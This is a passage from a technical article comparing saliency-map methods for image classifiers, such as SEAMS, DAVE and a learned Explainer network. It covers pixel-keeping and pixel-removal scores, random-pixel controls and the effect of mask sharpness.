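| DAVE | 56.4 | 64.7 | 76.7 |
| AttnLRP | 54.8 | 66.4 | 76.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 51.0 | 51.2 | 83.1 |
| iGOS++ | 42.8 | 27.4 | 76.2 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 30.8 | 23.2 | 71.6 |
| LeGrad | 26.0 | 23.2 | 71.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 23.7 | 44.4 | 70.4 |

SEAMS leads by 17.8 points when only the top-ranked pixels are kept, but it comes fourth when those pixels are removed first. Removing a small fragment that is sufficient for recognition leaves the rest of the object, from which the model can often still recognise it. The opposite probably applies to LeGrad and to Chefer and colleagues' method. Their coarse maps may cover most of the object, so removing the marked area destroys more of the evidence, while keeping only a tenth of the pixels preserves too little of it.

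A good fit to the object's box doesn't predict how well a map ranks at keeping or removing pixels. LeGrad and DAVE had nearly equal energy scores on ViT-B/16, yet DAVE ranks second at keeping pixels and ninth at removing them, while LeGrad ranks eighth at keeping them and joint first at removing them. Rong and colleagues designed ROAD partly to make rankings agree whichever pixels are removed first, but integrated gradients ranks first in one removal order and sixth in the other.

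The name "pixel deletion" can mislead, because the test reported under that name in both the SEAMS paper and Wróbel and colleagues removes the least relevant pixels first, so a high score is good. SEAMS scored 68.1 and DAVE 61.9, but this is further evidence of sufficiency and doesn't offset the fourth place in the table.

### Scattered pixels as a control

The figure of 74.2 percent is hard to judge without knowing what an arbitrary tenth of the pixels would achieve. Trędowicz and colleagues tested this on 100 images with two other networks, ViT-S/16 and the convolutional ConvNeXt-Tiny. The table gives the target's probability with 10 percent of the pixels kept:

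| Pixels kept | ViT-S/16 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 58.8 | 67.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 28.3 | 47.1 |
| Scattered at random | 51.6 | 43.9 |
| Box in the centre | 13.5 | 17.4 |

On ViT-S/16, random pixels score 23 points higher than integrated gradients and 38 points higher than the central box, although the random and box selections keep the same number of pixels and neither depends on the model. Five thousand scattered pixels sample the photograph about as densely as a 71 by 71 thumbnail, and ROAD's blending can rebuild a rough version of the whole picture from them. With a central box, the blending can fill in the rest of the picture only from the pixels at the box's border.

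A sufficiency score under ROAD depends both on how much the kept pixels matter to the model and on how well the removed pixels can be filled in from them. Integrated gradients may have chosen important pixels that were too close together to restore the image well. SEAMS's 7-point lead over random pixels on ViT-S/16 is therefore better evidence for its pixel ranking than its 30-point lead over integrated gradients. The ViT-B/16 comparison has no random-pixel control, so it is unclear how close evenly scattered pixels would have come to 74.2 percent.

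Random pixels would probably do worse on a small target. A tenth of the clock's pixels is about 78, roughly the number in a 9 by 9 thumbnail, which may be too few to recognise the clock.

Tightening the mask also lowered SEAMS's own score. In a test on 100 images, masks optimised for 50 steps preserved 79.6 percent of the target's probability, and those optimised for 500 steps preserved 73.1 percent. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that longer runs make the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer pixels. If a mask clearly marks only 2 percent of the image, the other 8 percent of a 10 percent pixel budget has to be chosen using values close to zero.

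### Several strawberries, two toppings and two architectures

Trędowicz and colleagues show fourteen pictures that contain several objects of the same class, including a basket of strawberries. DAVE marks all the strawberries, while SEAMS marks one or a few. The researchers attribute the contrast to the difference between sensitivity and sufficiency. DAVE credits every object that contributes to the score, although it isn't a pure measure of sensitivity because it leaves out part of the gradient.

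Both maps can be right in the earlier example of two hats, where the worn hat adds 4 points to the "hat" score and the other adds 3. If the only other class has a score of 0, softmax gives "hat" a probability of 0.999 with both hats, 0.98 with only the worn one and 0.95 with only the other. Removing either hat changes the score, so a map of the score should mark both, but either hat alone keeps the probability high, so SEAMS can leave one out. An object's absence from a SEAMS mask is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use it.

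SEAMS can still separate neighbouring things that belong to different classes. For a picture of a sundae, ViT-S/16 assigned a probability of 0.47 to "ice cream" and 0.44 to "chocolate sauce". The mask for "ice cream" concentrated on the white scoop, and the mask for "chocolate sauce" on the brown drizzle above it. Their budgets were 1.6 and 1.4 percent of the image, so the targets were as small as the clock. This is only one picture, and although it shows that the model didn't need a sharp view of the sauce to recognise the ice cream, the sauce may still have contributed.

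The masks also depend on the model. For class probabilities, masks from ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny had an average IoU of 0.13, compared with about 0.6 for masks from the same model with different random starting points. If SEAMS simply outlined the object, the two models' masks would agree much more. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that different architectures rely on different evidence.

Another result from the same paper weakens that conclusion. With the top 10 percent of pixels kept, masks made for ViT-S/16 preserved a probability of 53.6 percent on ConvNeXt-Tiny, close to the 58.8 percent on ViT-S/16 itself. Masks made for ConvNeXt-Tiny preserved 60.3 percent on ViT-S/16, nearly as much as the 67.7 percent on ConvNeXt-Tiny. Each network can evidently use much of what the other's mask keeps. When many small fragments are sufficient, two searches can select different ones even if both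 models use all of them.

### A network trained to draw the masks

SEAMS optimises a new mask for every picture. The learned Explainer in *What You See is What You Classify* does most of its work in advance: a second network learns to draw masks for a frozen classifier, and then needs only one pass per image to produce a full-resolution mask for every class. During training, it merges the masks of all the classes labelled in a picture and tries to reduce a loss with four parts:

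- **Classification.** The classifier should give the correct labels when it sees only the marked region.
- **Entropy.** It should be as undecided as possible when it sees only the rest.
- **Area.** The masks should be small, but each class in the picture should get at least a set minimum area and no more than a set maximum.
- **Smoothness.** Neighbouring pixels should have similar mask values.

The classifier affects only the first two parts, and the other two favour compact masks with abrupt edges. Suppose an image has 100 pixels and the area limits are 10 and 50. One mask gives 40 pixels a value of 0.5, and another gives 20 pixels a value of 1. Both masks have the same total value, but the soft mask pays an extra penalty of 0.05 because its ten highest values fall short of 1. According to the paper, the area limits and the smoothness term together favour sharp transitions.

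The Explainer's design is another source of sharpness. It is a DeepLabV3, a type of network made for outlining objects, and it learns from the true labels of thousands of pictures instead of the classifier's predictions. The researchers say it may sometimes have learned to detect objects better than the classifier. In those cases, its mask would show what the Explainer has learned about the object, much as the outlines redrawn by the Segment Anything Model could follow edges that CLIP had not used.

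But the classifier does influence the masks. In one picture without a bottle, the Explainer marked a region for "bottle", and the classifier gave "bottle" a probability of more than 60 percent. This suggests that the Explainer's mask reflected the classifier's mistake, although both networks may have made the same mistake independently because the region resembled a bottle.

The researchers trained the same Explainer design for the same classifiers with the loss from an older method, Real-Time Image Saliency, and those masks often spilled over the objects' borders. In pictures of dogs, when VGG16 was given only the region marked for "cat", it still assigned "dog" an average probability of 57.6 percent, compared with 5.9 percent with the new loss. Since only the loss and its settings changed, the tighter masks must come largely from the training objective rather than from the classifier.

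The drop to 5.9 percent is weaker evidence that the masks can separate a dog from a cat beside it. Most of the dog pictures probably contain no cat, and an empty "cat" mask would leave a black image. If the classifier then spread its probability evenly over the twenty classes, it would give "dog" about 5 percent.

Sharp masks can also include the wrong things. The Explainer's mask for a horse extends over the bars below it, while Grad-CAM, RISE, extremal perturbations and iGOS++ mainly mark the horse. For a train, all the methods also mark the tracks, which the researchers attribute to training pictures in which trains and tracks usually appear together. Because the methods agree on the tracks but not on the bars, the classifier is more likely to be using the tracks as context than the bars. Testing the role of the bars directly would require changing them and measuring the "horse" score.

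The masks have clean edges but don't fit the objects closely. On VOC with VGG16, their average IoU with the objects' outlines was 38.0 percent, compared with 33.7 percent for a mask that keeps the whole image. On COCO with ResNet50, it was 27.4 percent, slightly below the 29.6 percent for the whole image. Some of the mismatch may accurately reflect how the classifier works, because the masks for animals often mark only the head, which may be enough for the classifier to identify the animal.

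A stricter test of what makes the masks tight would be to train one Explainer for the dial-only classifier and another for the hallway classifier, with the same loss and the same pictures. If both masks stopped at the edge of the clock, the loss would be hiding the hallway classifier's reliance on the hat. If only the hallway classifier's mask included the hat, the difference would have to come from the classifiers.
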